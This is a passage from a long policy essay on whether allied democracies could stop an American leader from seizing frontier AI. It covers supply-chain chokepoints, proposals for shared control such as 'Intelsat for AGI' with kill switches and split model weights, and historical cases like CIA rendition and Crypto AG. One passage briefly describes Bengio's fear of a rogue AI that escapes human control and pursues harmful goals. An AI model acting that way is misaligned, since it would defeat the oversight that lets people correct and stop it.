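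The Netherlands clearly has an irreplaceable asset in EUV, but it is harder to judge which country would suffer more if the Dutch withheld it. Without new machines, the United States couldn't equip new factories for the most advanced chips. That would be a huge loss, but its existing factories would keep running. The Dutch would feel the damage sooner. ASML spent 16 billion euros on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU, so trouble at the company would quickly spread to others. The Dutch are also poorly placed in an escalating dispute. Casteels points out that they have few substitutes for American markets and components. They also rely on the United States for their defence through NATO. One interviewee said that using ASML as a weapon would take "a Dutch level of risk acceptance that they have not been prepared to show".

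Taiwan has more leverage than the Netherlands but is less able to use it. American customers would run short of new AI chips much sooner if TSMC stopped supplying them than if Dutch machines stopped arriving. But Taiwan would lose its most important customers, and the harm to its security could be even greater. China claims the island, the United States is its main arms supplier, and no treaty obliges Washington to defend it. Cutting off American data centres would therefore antagonise the country whose support Taiwan most needs.

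Japan may be the ally that could do the most harm by cutting off supplies, relative to its own direct losses. Photoresist earns its makers little compared with the value of the chips that depend on it, and factories use it up constantly. But most of the advanced factories that would run short are in Taiwan. Japan also relies on its defence treaty with the United States, and on the American forces it hosts, for protection against China and North Korea.

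South Korea's high-bandwidth memory is easier to replace, at least in part, because the American company Micron also makes it. If Seoul withheld it, Korean memory companies would lose very valuable customers. American troops also help defend the country against the North. In December 2024, Washington extended its export controls to Korean memory without Seoul's consent.

The United States also depends on its alliances. It uses its bases in Japan and South Korea for its own purposes, above all to counter China, and would lose a great deal by leaving. Forethought builds its advice to middle powers on a similar point, that the United States needs them to beat China. An American threat to withdraw protection might therefore be a bluff. But if a South Korean president acted on that assumption and was wrong, South Korea could lose a war, while the United States would lose bases and influence.

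None of the four meets all three conditions. But the conditions apply to one country at a time, and several suppliers acting together would be harder to replace and punish.

### Leicht's argument from American politics

Leicht, a fellow at Carnegie, reaches a similar conclusion in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* without relying much on chips. He sees no way that an American government would let another country dictate its AI policy. In his view, the subject is too polarised and standing up to foreigners is too easy a political win at home. Washington also considers full control over domestic AI development a strategic necessity. He doesn't think a change of party would alter this much, since a Democratic administration would not be keen on European regulation of American AI companies either.

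Leicht criticises AI safety advocates who want to use middle powers to influence how American companies develop AI. He expects the EU's AI Act to have little force where it matters, because a company that finds a rule too burdensome can ask the US administration for help. A paper by Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, describes a plan in which middle powers threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. Leicht credits the paper with honesty about what coercion would take, but he calls the plan an all-in strategy with no way to back out, in which every member would gain by defecting.

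If Leicht is right, an embargo could help a leader who had seized AI infrastructure. The leader could present the embargo as a foreign attack and ask the public for support, and Americans who disliked the seizure might dislike Dutch interference more. That danger seems real, but Leicht's argument works best against demands that few Americans support. A foreign government that objects to a seizure is in a different position from one that tries to regulate American companies, because a faction that took over the country's data centres would have opponents in Congress, the courts and the companies themselves, some of whom might welcome outside pressure.

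He concedes that countries with a large part in the chip supply chain have "real leverage". Using it would be economically suicidal, he writes, but they might feel they had no choice if the next few years went badly enough. Losing access to AI systems that their economies relied on would probably be bad enough.

Leicht's advice to middle powers has changed. In *A roadmap for AI middle powers*, he recommended that they find a bottleneck between AI progress and its real-world effects and build their economic and foreign policy around it. In a later interview that Reed posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, he proposed that allied democracies build their own frontier models together, for around $500 billion over four years. The size of that proposal strongly suggests he doesn't think bottlenecks alone would keep these countries safe.

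### What a dispute over China can show

The interview study is weaker evidence about a seizure than it first appears, because the dispute concerned ASML's sales to China. The Dutch never threatened to withhold machines from American factories, which would have been an absurd response to a dispute over selling second-best equipment to a third country. Former officials may not mention Dutch retaliation simply because nobody had threatened any. Their silence shows that owning a chokepoint wasn't enough by itself to intimidate Washington, but not how Washington would have responded to an explicit threat.

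The Dutch also agreed with part of what the Americans wanted. Their view of China had hardened over these years, and their ministers cited Dutch security when they announced the controls, although they preferred reducing their dependence on Chinese imports to restricting exports. A government will usually compromise with an ally it thinks is asking for too much, too soon, but it may be much less willing to compromise with one it thinks has become a danger to it.

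The stakes were also far lower than they would be in a seizure. ASML had a lot of money at risk, since China accounted for 70 per cent of its immersion DUV sales in 2024, but the Netherlands' independence was never in question. No sensible minister would risk NATO's protection for those sales, but one might if an American leader had gained sole control of the AI systems that ran Dutch hospitals, banks and defences. However, a leader with that much power would also have every reason to use finance and defence against the Netherlands, which Biden's officials never came close to doing. Higher stakes would therefore make the Dutch more likely to refuse, but would not make their refusal more likely to succeed.

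Allies can also threaten to relax their export controls on China, which is a cheaper threat than a cut-off. CSIS points out that American action alone has limited effect against China while the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control key steps in the supply chain. Ghori, writing for Bond University, argues that if the Dutch relaxed their controls, or even hinted that they might, the balance of leverage would shift overnight. Such a threat would cost ASML no sales and could bring it more, so it avoids the costs that make a cut-off so unattractive.

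American rules already guard against this, though. The exemptions of 2023 and 2024 depend on partners keeping their own export controls, and if the Dutch took the older DUV machines off their control list, the zero de minimis rule would apply to those machines again. ASML could then sell them to China under Dutch rules but would still need an American licence. Selling without one would put its access to American parts and customers at risk. Carrying out the threat in response to a seizure would also strengthen China's AI industry, and an American leader could cite the threat as proof that emergency control had been necessary.

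### Restraint that depends on who governs

Washington's desire for its allies' voluntary cooperation limited how it used its power in this dispute, though this isn't the check that chokepoint theory predicts. For about two years, mostly for this reason, it held back a tool that would probably have got it what it wanted sooner. The Biden administration had also earned goodwill by working closely with Europe and Japan on sanctions and export controls against Russia. Kilcrease thinks this goodwill helped secure the deal, and describes it as hard to measure but "not trivial". An administration that values its allies' cooperation in this way would hesitate to take sole control of infrastructure they relied on, even if nobody threatened it.

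But no law requires that hesitation, and a new president can drop it. American policy has shown less of it since then, for example in the June 2026 order that cut Europeans off from Anthropic's strongest models. In July 2026, Casteels reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told ASML's executives that Washington believed one of their EUV machines might have reached China. ASML denied it and said it could account for every machine through remote monitoring. Quell (2026) reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* that the Dutch trade minister told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" over a bill in Congress to restrict the company further. Casteels describes the bill as bipartisan, so the pressure no longer comes only from the White House.

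Concern for allies could still prevent some kinds of capture. For example, a president who took temporary charge of the largest data centres in a crisis would have to decide whether to let foreign governments and companies keep their access. Officials who value alliances would argue for letting them, and might win. They would have much less influence over a leader who had planned the seizure from the start and already accepted that the allies would be furious.

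## The view that allies should build shared control on purpose

Some people, including Belfield, want allied governments to agree beforehand who votes on the most powerful AI systems, where the data centres are located and who holds the keys. They think the existing safeguards are too weak, because voters can replace a president who values allies with one who doesn't, and the owner of a chokepoint may be afraid to use it. Others have since worked out more detailed designs, which differ mainly in how much they would require of the United States.

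### Bengio's network of laboratories

The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, made an early case for shared control in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023). He mainly feared rogue AI, meaning a system that escapes human control and pursues harmful goals, and wanted researchers to build defensive AI against it. But he also worried about who would control these defensive systems. He wrote that if a single democracy had the most advanced systems and a political upheaval crippled its democracy, all of humanity could be in danger.

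Bengio therefore proposed a network of laboratories in many democracies. Governments would pay for most of the research, but the laboratories would be independent nonprofits whose rules forbade using AI for military or economic dominance. They would share their discoveries and keep the sensitive ones from everyone else. An umbrella organisation would set safety standards and might pool some of the compute. Bengio wanted no single point of failure, so that if one country lost its democracy or one laboratory created a rogue AI, the others would have AI of comparable power.

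Bengio's network could work without anyone withholding anything, because the remaining laboratories would only need to keep up with the seized one. But that takes a similar amount of compute, and a government that seized its national laboratory could also commandeer the private data centres around it. In October 2025 the United States had AI computing power equal to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 between them, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). The network would therefore be a poor safeguard if the United States fell, though a good one if Canada or France did.

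Bengio kept the network in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (2024), but suggested that its multilateral laboratories might develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) itself as well as defences against it. He also warned of a self-coup, in which a leader already in office seizes powers that the law denies him. To enforce an AGI treaty, governments would need a way to check one another's compliance. He wrote that no reliable method existed, but that bottlenecks in the chip supply chain might make one possible.

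By 2025 Bengio was treating the United States as one of the dangers. Hemmadi (2025), in *Bengio says Canada can't go it alone*, reports him urging Canada to band together with like-minded democracies or face domination by the United States, China and their technology companies. A month later he co-authored the *Blueprint*, which plans a coalition without the United States or China.

Bengio's latest statements put more weight on global rules. In his September 2026 speech at the UN Security Council, he named concentration of power as one of three global threats, along with catastrophic misuse and loss of control. His *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025) describes much the same three. He told the Council that governments should license frontier AI as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and he didn't mention the network. In October he joined 400 scientists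 in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). A regulator could refuse permission for a dangerous system, but if a government ignored the refusal, other countries would have no comparable AI to fall back on, which is the danger the network was meant to remove.

### The design of Intelsat for AGI

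Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) offers the most detailed design and includes a draft treaty. The design is called "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* recounts that members' votes depended on how much they used the system, and that an American company managed Intelsat for the first 15 years.

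Forethought defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Member governments would develop it in one joint project and stop training frontier models anywhere else. With no competitor close behind, the project could slow down or pause at dangerous moments. Oversight by several democracies would also make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Forethought expects many of the specifics to be wrong and has no current plans to continue the research. It published the design in case political feeling changes suddenly and leaders want a plan at short notice.

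The core idea, from Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is that allies would get real influence over a small number of decisions and the United States would run everything else from day to day. Washington would be more likely to accept such a project, which would also be less bureaucratic.

Nine countries would found it. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand qualify because they already share secret intelligence as the Five Eyes. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany qualify because their place in the chip supply chain gives them what Forethought calls hard power over AI development. Joining would, in effect, give these four a vote, a key and a switch in addition to their uncertain power to refuse a shipment.

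Taiwan is not among the founding members, despite TSMC's lead in advanced chips. Forethought left it out to improve the chances that China would join later as an ordinary member, since the US presumably wouldn't accept China as a founder. Taiwan could still buy shares as "Chinese Taipei", perhaps at a discount in return for chip factories. But it would have no key or kill switch, while New Zealand would have both despite mattering very little to chipmaking.

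Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic, unless the project approved. They would also have to let the project check that the new model couldn't do much to automate AI research. Outside countries that kept to the same limit would be "in good standing" and would receive a share of the profits, access to some models and a commitment that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut all other countries out of trade in AI.

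### Counting the votes

Countries would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent, the other eight founders would share 15 per cent, and countries in good standing would share 10 per cent. Other members could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Companies could also buy shares, but would get no votes.

Under Forethought's draft treaty, the United States would have 52 per cent of the vote and all the other shareholders together would have 48 per cent. Most decisions take a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions take two thirds of the vote, so none could pass without its support. These include choosing the company that develops the AI, limiting what values the AI may have, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty.

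Washington couldn't pass one alone either. With all eight other founders, it would have 52 + 15 = 67 per cent, just enough. If the eight had equal shares of about 1.9 per cent and one dissented, the total would drop to 65.1 per cent, and Washington would need votes from outside the founding group. The rest of the world would hold 33 per cent, a third of a point too little to block anything, so the nine founders could overrule it if they all agreed.

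A major decision would also need the consent of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States would need at least five other founders to agree, however large its shareholding, and any four founders could block the decision.

These figures assume that every share counts towards the total. The draft treaty has no clause on unsold shares or shares that companies own. If those shares don't count, the United States starts with 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 per cent, and can make major decisions by itself. The 10 per cent for countries in good standing may not count either, because the draft treaty gives only members influence over decisions, and a country can be in good standing without joining.

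| Shares that count | United States alone | With all eight other founders |
|---|---|---|
| All shares | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Founders' shares only | 77.6% | 100% |

Since 52 is exactly two thirds of 78, Washington would lose this power once more than 78 votes counted. To pass 78, other governments would have to buy just over 1 of the 23 points on sale if the shares of countries in good standing count, or more than 11 if they don't. They might never get more than 11 if companies bought most of the points first.

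Requiring six founders to consent would solve the problem, but Forethought states this rule only in the main text, not in the draft treaty. The draft also omits the kill switches and the divided weights. Because an amendment counts as a major decision, a United States with two thirds of the votes could rewrite the whole agreement without any other member's consent. Negotiators could fix this by adding a sentence or two, and allied lawyers would presumably insist that they do.

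The list of major decisions may be harder to fix, because American control of ordinary business is supposed to make the plan acceptable in Washington. For example, the project could change the 10²⁷ limit as technology advanced, but Forethought doesn't list that as a major decision. Washington could therefore lower the limit on its allies' own training with a simple majority, though enforcing the new limit would take a two-thirds majority.

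Board seats could also cause trouble, because only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment would get one. If the eight allies split their 15 per cent in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would not get a seat. Nor might the Netherlands, whose control of ASML is a large part of the reason for inviting it.

### Keys, switches and sites

Forethought also proposes physical safeguards, because voting rules matter little if one government can seize the machines. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, where electricity is generally cheaper and easier to expand, and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require the agreement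 of two thirds of the founders.

Forethought suggests a standard cryptographic method for this, Shamir's secret sharing. In a six-of-nine version, the project would encode the key in a curve that takes six points to determine, and give each of the nine founders one point. Any six founders could pool their points to reconstruct the curve and read off the key, but five would learn nothing about the key.

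Washington would therefore need five of its eight partners to unlock a model, while any six of the eight could unlock it without Washington. The Five Eyes would be one key short, so they would need at least one of the four chip states. Those four could keep the weights locked if they all refused to cooperate. The allies would have much more power over the keys than over the votes. If six of them unlocked the weights against American wishes, they would probably be breaking the treaty, but that is unlikely to stop them if Washington had broken it first.

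A president who seized the American sites would have half of the project's compute and one key. The other founders would have the other half and enough keys to run the model on it. That is fairly close to the balance Bengio wanted in 2023, although the president could also seize American companies' private data centres and run whatever other models those companies had. This all assumes that the keys and switches still work when a data centre's host country has turned against the agreement.

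Six founders must use their keys to start a model, but apparently any one founder can use a kill switch to stop the data centres. That would be useful in an emergency, but it would also let New Zealand, or a hacker who had broken into its government's systems, shut down the most important computers in the world. Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept this. It describes a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a set fraction of the chips and can destroy only those. No ally could then stop the American share of the project, which is the share that a president would seize.

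### Three other ways to divide control

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes putting all advanced AI research in a single, very secure facility and banning it everywhere else. Cloud companies would block large training runs. Members would enforce the plan through existing chokepoints, using export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment against countries that stayed out or cheated. Any country could join and share the benefits.

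Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether this is politically feasible, and they give no voting rule. They do ask for a neutral and secure site, which would help because whoever seized a single facility would get everything. They also accept that a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories might be more flexible, but less secure and harder to control.

Abecassis and colleagues write for countries they call bridge powers, which have substantial AI talent and equipment but too little to compete alone. Under their proposal, these countries would pool compute, data and researchers, and would probably license the resulting models to members. The partnership couldn't stop the US government from seizing AI infrastructure, but it would give members an alternative if Washington cut them off again, as it did in June 2026.

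But the partnership would run on American chips. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in their endnotes that access to compute means American processors in practice, and that they assume this supply will continue in their figures for planned European data centres. Washington could therefore hold up the project with the same export rules it used on ASML. Abecassis and colleagues also leave open how members would vote and whether any of them could halt the work. They ask for quick decisions and operational freedom for managers, which would speed up the project but weaken each member's check on it.

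A more drastic plan, multi-sovereign deterrence, would gather most of the world's frontier compute at a few remote sites under one international organisation. The organisation would supervise research and let members use the resulting models for approved purposes. A minority of members could together switch off computing sites remotely. The suggested threshold is about 30 per cent, or three members out of nine, though it could be higher. That is low enough that a majority couldn't protect a dangerous project by ignoring it, and high enough that a single hostile member couldn't shut everything down.

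If the switches failed, a state could fire missiles at a site as a last resort. Putting sites in remote areas would limit deaths, but an attack on American soil could still start a war between nuclear powers. A president who doubts that the Dutch would risk ASML has even more reason to doubt that anyone would risk such a war.

| Design | Members | What they share | Who can stop it | Who can use it |
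|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, then any country that invests | Costs, profits, data centres and pieces of the weights | Apparently any founder, with a kill switch; any four, by refusing their keys | Deployment takes two thirds of votes and six founders |
| MAGIC | Any country that signs | One facility, its benefits and a ban on advanced AI elsewhere | The facility itself, if it can't prove a system safe; no rule for members | Its own researchers; members get results that pass safety checks |
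| Blueprint for bridge powers | Countries other than the United States and China | Compute, researchers, data and costs | Left open | Members, probably under licence |
| Multi-sovereign deterrence | Willing states first, ideally all AI powers later | Most frontier compute, at a few sites | The organisation; about 30 per cent of members; one state by force | Members, for approved and monitored purposes |

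### What Washington would gain

The United States already leads in AI, so it needs a reason to give eight other governments keys and switches. The main incentive in Forethought's proposal is a monopoly on AGI that Washington would largely control. Allies would share the cost, contribute researchers and guarantee supplies of chips and equipment. Some of the best American researchers might also be reluctant to join a purely national project and more willing to accept strict security rules in an international one.

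Cost-sharing is a weak reason for the United States to join. Founders would invest in proportion to their equity, so the eight allies would together pay only 15 per cent of the cost. If a training run cost $1 trillion, which Forethought expects by the end of the decade on current trends, they would pay $150 billion. American companies also pay for most of the current expansion themselves. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, five of them will probably spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI. Joining could move part of that cost from shareholders to taxpayers.

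Allies can make a better offer with their researchers. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers came from, or worked in, countries other than the United States and China. Many of those born abroad presumably work for American companies already. Forethought suggests they might become uneasy if they were helping one country to dominate their own.

Washington would value guaranteed supplies more if it feared losing them, but the former officials interviewed for *Challenges to Chokepoints* weren't worried about that. The United States can also try to secure its supplies without giving anyone else a vote. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, an effort to make the AI supply chain more secure. Leicht finds it plausible that the American government or its AI companies could buy up supply-chain assets in allied countries. In Aventine's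 *The Fight to Keep AI from Becoming a Two-Nation Technology* (2026), he calls Pax Silica an early sign of such thinking.

Forethought also counts the checks and balances themselves as a benefit to the United States. A sitting president is unlikely to agree, but an administration that expected to lose the next election and feared what its successor might do with AGI could, because foreign keys would bind the successor too. Congress might also prefer a project that no president could take over alone. These seem to be the best reasons on the list, but they depend on Americans distrusting one another more than they distrust their allies.

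### Whether allies could threaten Washington into joining

Forethought also lists threats. Suppliers could withhold processors and EUV machines from the United States, or offer to sell them to China. Allies could ban their citizens from working on American AI projects and close their markets to American AI. They could build a rival AGI programme, or buy up chips and promise to use them only in an international project. Some could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or war.

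The supply threats have the same weaknesses as before. The supplier would suffer badly, and American rules apply to many of the goods it sells to China. The founders also couldn't withhold most AI processors without help from Taiwan, which makes them but isn't a founder. Buying up chips would be difficult too, because the United States can restrict their export.

Bans on workers and products are more believable, since no country would have to sacrifice its most valuable company. But a researcher in California could ignore the ban or apply for American citizenship. The Netherlands and Germany couldn't close their markets on their own, because the EU decides their trade policy and isn't a founder. A ban would also harm the countries that imposed it. Abecassis and colleagues warn that countries that limit their use of frontier AI to avoid dependence will fall behind in economic and military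 strength, and the gap would grow as long as the ban lasted.

Threats of attack are the least credible, because most of the eight rely on the United States for their defence and only one of them, the United Kingdom, has nuclear weapons.

A rival programme would give the allies an alternative, if they could afford one. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading computing cluster will cost about $21 billion in 2028 and a leading training run nearly $7 billion. A group of rich countries could pay for one of each, but a company at the frontier needs several. Leicht estimates that the whole effort would cost $500 billion, and that figure rises by about $100 billion with every six months of delay, according to *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*. Spread over four years, $500 billion is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the five American companies are spending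 in 2026. Brookings concludes that no coalition of middle powers can approach that level of spending.

Abecassis and colleagues answer that an allied project wouldn't have to match the leading companies' spending. They point to DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came fairly close to the frontier by using much less money more efficiently. That may be enough for a useful fallback. But a rival would frighten Washington only if it looked as if it might win, or was at least reckless enough to make the race more dangerous. Forethought does include a threat to cut corners on safety, but carrying it out would endanger the allies too.

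Forethought admits that many of these threats look unlikely today. It expects governments to behave differently if they believe that AGI is close and that a country without it could lose all power over its future. They might then accept enormous losses to avoid being shut out. But Forethought thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as about as important as electricity or the internet, in which case the extreme threats remain hard to believe.

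Forethought adds that the threats may not need to be very credible, because the project requires so little of the United States. The voting rules do require little, since they leave Washington in charge of most business. But accepting the kill switches would be a major concession, because they would let eight foreign leaders turn off the country's most important computers. Without the switches and the divided weights, the allies could vote against a seizure but would have no physical way to resist one inside the project. To get that protection, they will need either much stronger threats or an American government that wants to bind its successors.

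Forethought therefore wants the other democracies to form a coalition first and negotiate with Washington as a group. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and urges Britain to help. So far, middle powers have mostly issued statements. In September 2026, 20 countries at the UN called for stronger oversight of AI while the United States rejected any push to regulate it, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). In November, six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call, and the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) refers to a "common responsibility" to build safe AI. The United States didn't sign, and the signatories gave one another no votes, keys or switches.

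Even a coalition without the United States would have to settle who controls what it builds. Leicht told Aventine that he couldn't imagine enough middle powers putting in substantial money and infrastructure without clashing over control. Bengio acknowledged the difficulty but thought countries should try anyway, if only to practice governing such systems together.

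## The view that shared control only slows governments that act together

Governments that practised running powerful AI together might also learn to misuse it together. A rule that requires six governments to agree can stop a president who acts alone, but if all six want the same thing, it can only delay them, perhaps for just the few weeks they need to agree on terms. They could then use the AI to track protesters in all their countries, or to break into the networks of a poorer country that had refused them a trade deal. This wouldn't require a coup, and every government in the group might be freely elected and follow its own laws.

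Sceptics of shared control also worry that a joint AI project would be a more attractive target for seizure. Someone who wants sole control of frontier AI today has to take over several competing companies. A joint project would put the best models in one organisation, and a design such as Intelsat for AGI would stop its members from training rival models. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) warns that a single project might provoke earlier and more serious attacks than several would. The warning mainly concerns China stealing the model weights, but an ambitious politician at home might want them too.

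### Nine governments and six keys

Suppose that nine governments each hold a key and any six can unlock the AI. Over the next ten years, say, each has a 5 per cent chance of falling to leaders who would abuse it, whatever happens to the others. The chance that at least six fall is

P = Σ C(9, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁹⁻ᵏ, for k = 6 to 9

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k governments out of nine. That comes to about one in 870,000. If one government had sole control, the chance would be one in twenty, so sharing looks like an enormous improvement.

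Most of the improvement depends on each government's risk staying the same whatever happens to the others. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance of a shock, such as a war or a wave of terrorist attacks, that turns all nine governments at once. The risk is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00000115, or about 1 per cent, which is about 8,700 times higher than without the shock. Requiring seven keys, or even all nine, wouldn't lower it below 1 per cent. Sharing would still reduce the risk, because a government with sole control would face the same shock on top of its own 5 per cent, for a total of about 6 per cent.

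A real shock would probably turn some governments and not others. If it gave each one an even chance of turning, six or more would turn about a quarter of the time, and the overall risk would be 0.25 per cent. Extra keys help against this kind of shock, but they also make useful action harder. Suppose the nine need to unlock the AI quickly to defend against a cyberattack, and each well-meaning government consents 80 per cent of the time. Fewer than six would consent about 9 per cent of the time, and the defence would then fail.

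| Keys required | Risk of abuse, no common shock | With a 1% shock that turns all nine | With a 1% shock that gives each an even chance of turning | Needed action fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 1 in 30,000 | 1.0% | 0.50% | 2% |
| 6 of 9 | 1 in 870,000 | 1.0% | 0.25% | 9% |
| 7 of 9 | 1 in 39 million | 1.0% | 0.09% | 26% |
| 9 of 9 | 1 in 512 billion | 1.0% | 0.002% | 87% |

Governments can also stop the AI by mistake. If any one of the nine can halt the system, and each has a 2 per cent chance of doing so wrongly, the chance of a wrongful halt is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 per cent. If 2 per cent is an annual figure, the chance over ten years is about 84 per cent. Requiring three governments to agree on a halt, as in multi-sovereign deterrence, would cut the 17 per cent to about 0.06 per cent. But two honest governments could then not halt the system to stop the other seven.

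Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the example simplifies a great deal. It gives New Zealand the same weight as the United States, which would have half the data centres in the Intelsat design. It also assumes that captured governments would cooperate, but six nationalist leaders might loathe one another and refuse to share anything, so the true risk could be lower. Well-meaning governments would read much the same intelligence and might hesitate together. If they always made the same choice, the needed action would fail 20 per cent of the time under any of these rules.

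The example also leaves out the sceptics' main worry, because it includes only governments taken over by abusive leaders. Ordinary elected governments might also consent to an abuse, especially when they are frightened and a powerful ally asks them to.

### The governments that helped the CIA

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA held terrorism suspects in secret prisons outside the United States. It also transferred suspects to foreign governments for interrogation without legal process, which is called extraordinary rendition. Torture was common in both programmes. *Globalizing Torture* (Singh, 2013), a report for the Open Society Foundations, identified 136 people whom the CIA and its partners reportedly held or transferred in these programmes, and as many as 54 foreign governments that reportedly took part. Some governments hosted prisons or carried out interrogations, while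 others passed on intelligence or let CIA planes use their airports.

The United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and Germany are on Singh's list. With the United States, they make up five of the nine governments that would found Intelsat for AGI, one fewer than the six needed to unlock its models. The comparison is rough, because letting a plane refuel is a much smaller act than helping to unlock the models. But it suggests that 1 per cent may be too low an estimate of the chance that a shock would lead many democracies into the same abuse.

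The partner governments never voted on the rendition programme. The CIA could ask each government for a small contribution, and if one refused, it could try another. Rendition is therefore weak evidence of what these governments would have done if six of them had needed to approve the whole programme. It is better evidence of how governments consent to something without looking at it closely.

On 4 October 2001, NATO's members agreed on measures to support the United States, including blanket clearance for military flights connected with operations against terrorism. Marty, a Swiss politician, later investigated secret detentions for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. His report, *Secret detentions and illegal transfers of detainees* (2007), concluded that NATO authorisations of 4 October, some of them still secret, had been a basis for secret deals between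 the United States and individual countries. NATO (2007) replied on the day the report came out that no such secret agreement had ever existed. It said that its members had published the measures at the time they were agreed and that countries arranged any flights between themselves.

Even by NATO's own account, its members approved a whole class of flights before anyone knew what the planes would carry. A separate inquiry by the Council of Europe's Secretary General found that blanket overflight rights didn't appear to allow any meaningful human rights controls. Governments that share an AI system could make the same mistake. If six of them gave standing approval for "counter-terrorism", they would be approving every later use that someone could describe that way.

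The CIA also kept its hosts from learning much. Marty found that the CIA itself ran the prisons in Poland and Romania between 2003 and 2005. Local staff guarded the outer perimeter, and local authorities were not supposed to know how many prisoners there were or who they were. But he concluded that the highest authorities in both countries knew about the CIA's illegal activities.

Besides failing to restrain the United States, the partners helped its officials avoid restraints at home. Marty points out that the abductions and detentions always took place outside American territory, and that courts would no doubt have ruled them unlawful inside it. A government in an AI project with data centres in several countries could get round the law in a similar way. For example, if its courts forbade it to monitor its citizens with AI, it could ask a partner to do the monitoring and share the results.

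Because so many countries were involved, victims had more places to seek justice. The CIA abducted Khaled El-Masri with Macedonia's help. American courts dismissed his lawsuit because it involved state secrets, but the European Court of Human Rights later ruled in his favour against Macedonia. According to Singh, by early 2013 only Italy's courts had convicted officials over rendition, and only Canada had apologised to a victim. All this came years after the abuse, and several partner governments had used secrecy to obstruct their own courts and parliaments.

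### Crypto AG and a partner that left

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it in equal shares for about $5.75 million. The Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a republished Washington Post investigation, reports that the company made secure machines for friendly governments and rigged ones for everyone else. More than 120 countries bought its machines, and the two agencies split the profits.

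The Germans objected to some of this, and were taken aback that the Americans would spy on NATO members such as Spain, Greece, Turkey and Italy. But the spying continued, and the BND stayed in the operation for more than twenty years. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto salesman who didn't know the machines were rigged, and held him for almost a year. According to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?*, the German government then put pressure on the BND, which left the operation in 1993 and sold its half of the company to the CIA. The operation ran for another 25 years.

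Germany could leave, but it couldn't shut the operation down by doing so. A treaty on shared AI could avoid this problem by destroying a departing member's key instead of letting another member buy it. But if three of nine governments left and the rule still required six keys, the remaining six would all have to agree. If each independently consented 80 per cent of the time, they would fail to take a needed action 74 per cent of the time.

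Other governments discovered the secret and used it, which gave each of their intelligence services its own reason to keep quiet. *Fall Crypto AG* (GPDel, 2020), the report of the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, found that the Swiss foreign intelligence service learned in 1993 who owned the company. Instead of exposing the operation, the service collected technical information so that it could break the codes too, and later did so with American consent. Nobody told the responsible Swiss minister until 2019. *Maximator* (Jacobs, 2020) revealed a secret alliance of Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France that began in the late 1970s. Its members exchanged the algorithms used in Crypto's weakened machines, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a translation of the Swiss findings with commentary.

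Crypto AG was a less clear-cut abuse than rendition. All major powers spy on foreign governments, and the Swiss committee found that its country's part had been lawful. But some customers used the machines for terrible things. In 1975, five South American governments founded Operation Condor to hunt down their opponents abroad. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a Condor unit in Buenos Aires launched 21 operations in Europe and elsewhere. The National Security Archive's *Operation Condor Countries Used Crypto AG Devices* (2020) reports that these governments didn't realise the CIA owned the company. DW writes that the Western agencies knew when coups were planned and massacres committed, though it is unclear whether they told their own governments.

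In Operation Condor, governments pooled their power to abuse it. An exile is safer when the government next door has no interest in helping the one at home. Once the South American intelligence services worked together, crossing a border offered much less protection. Condor's members were not a group of democracies, so the case provides little evidence of how often democratic partners would do the same, but it does show how badly people can suffer when governments cooperate well.

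### Several competing developers

One way to reduce the danger that partners will act together is to keep their projects separate. Before it published its Intelsat design, Forethought considered whether Western countries should combine their AGI development in one project. It thought the answer was very unclear, but its best guess was that a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

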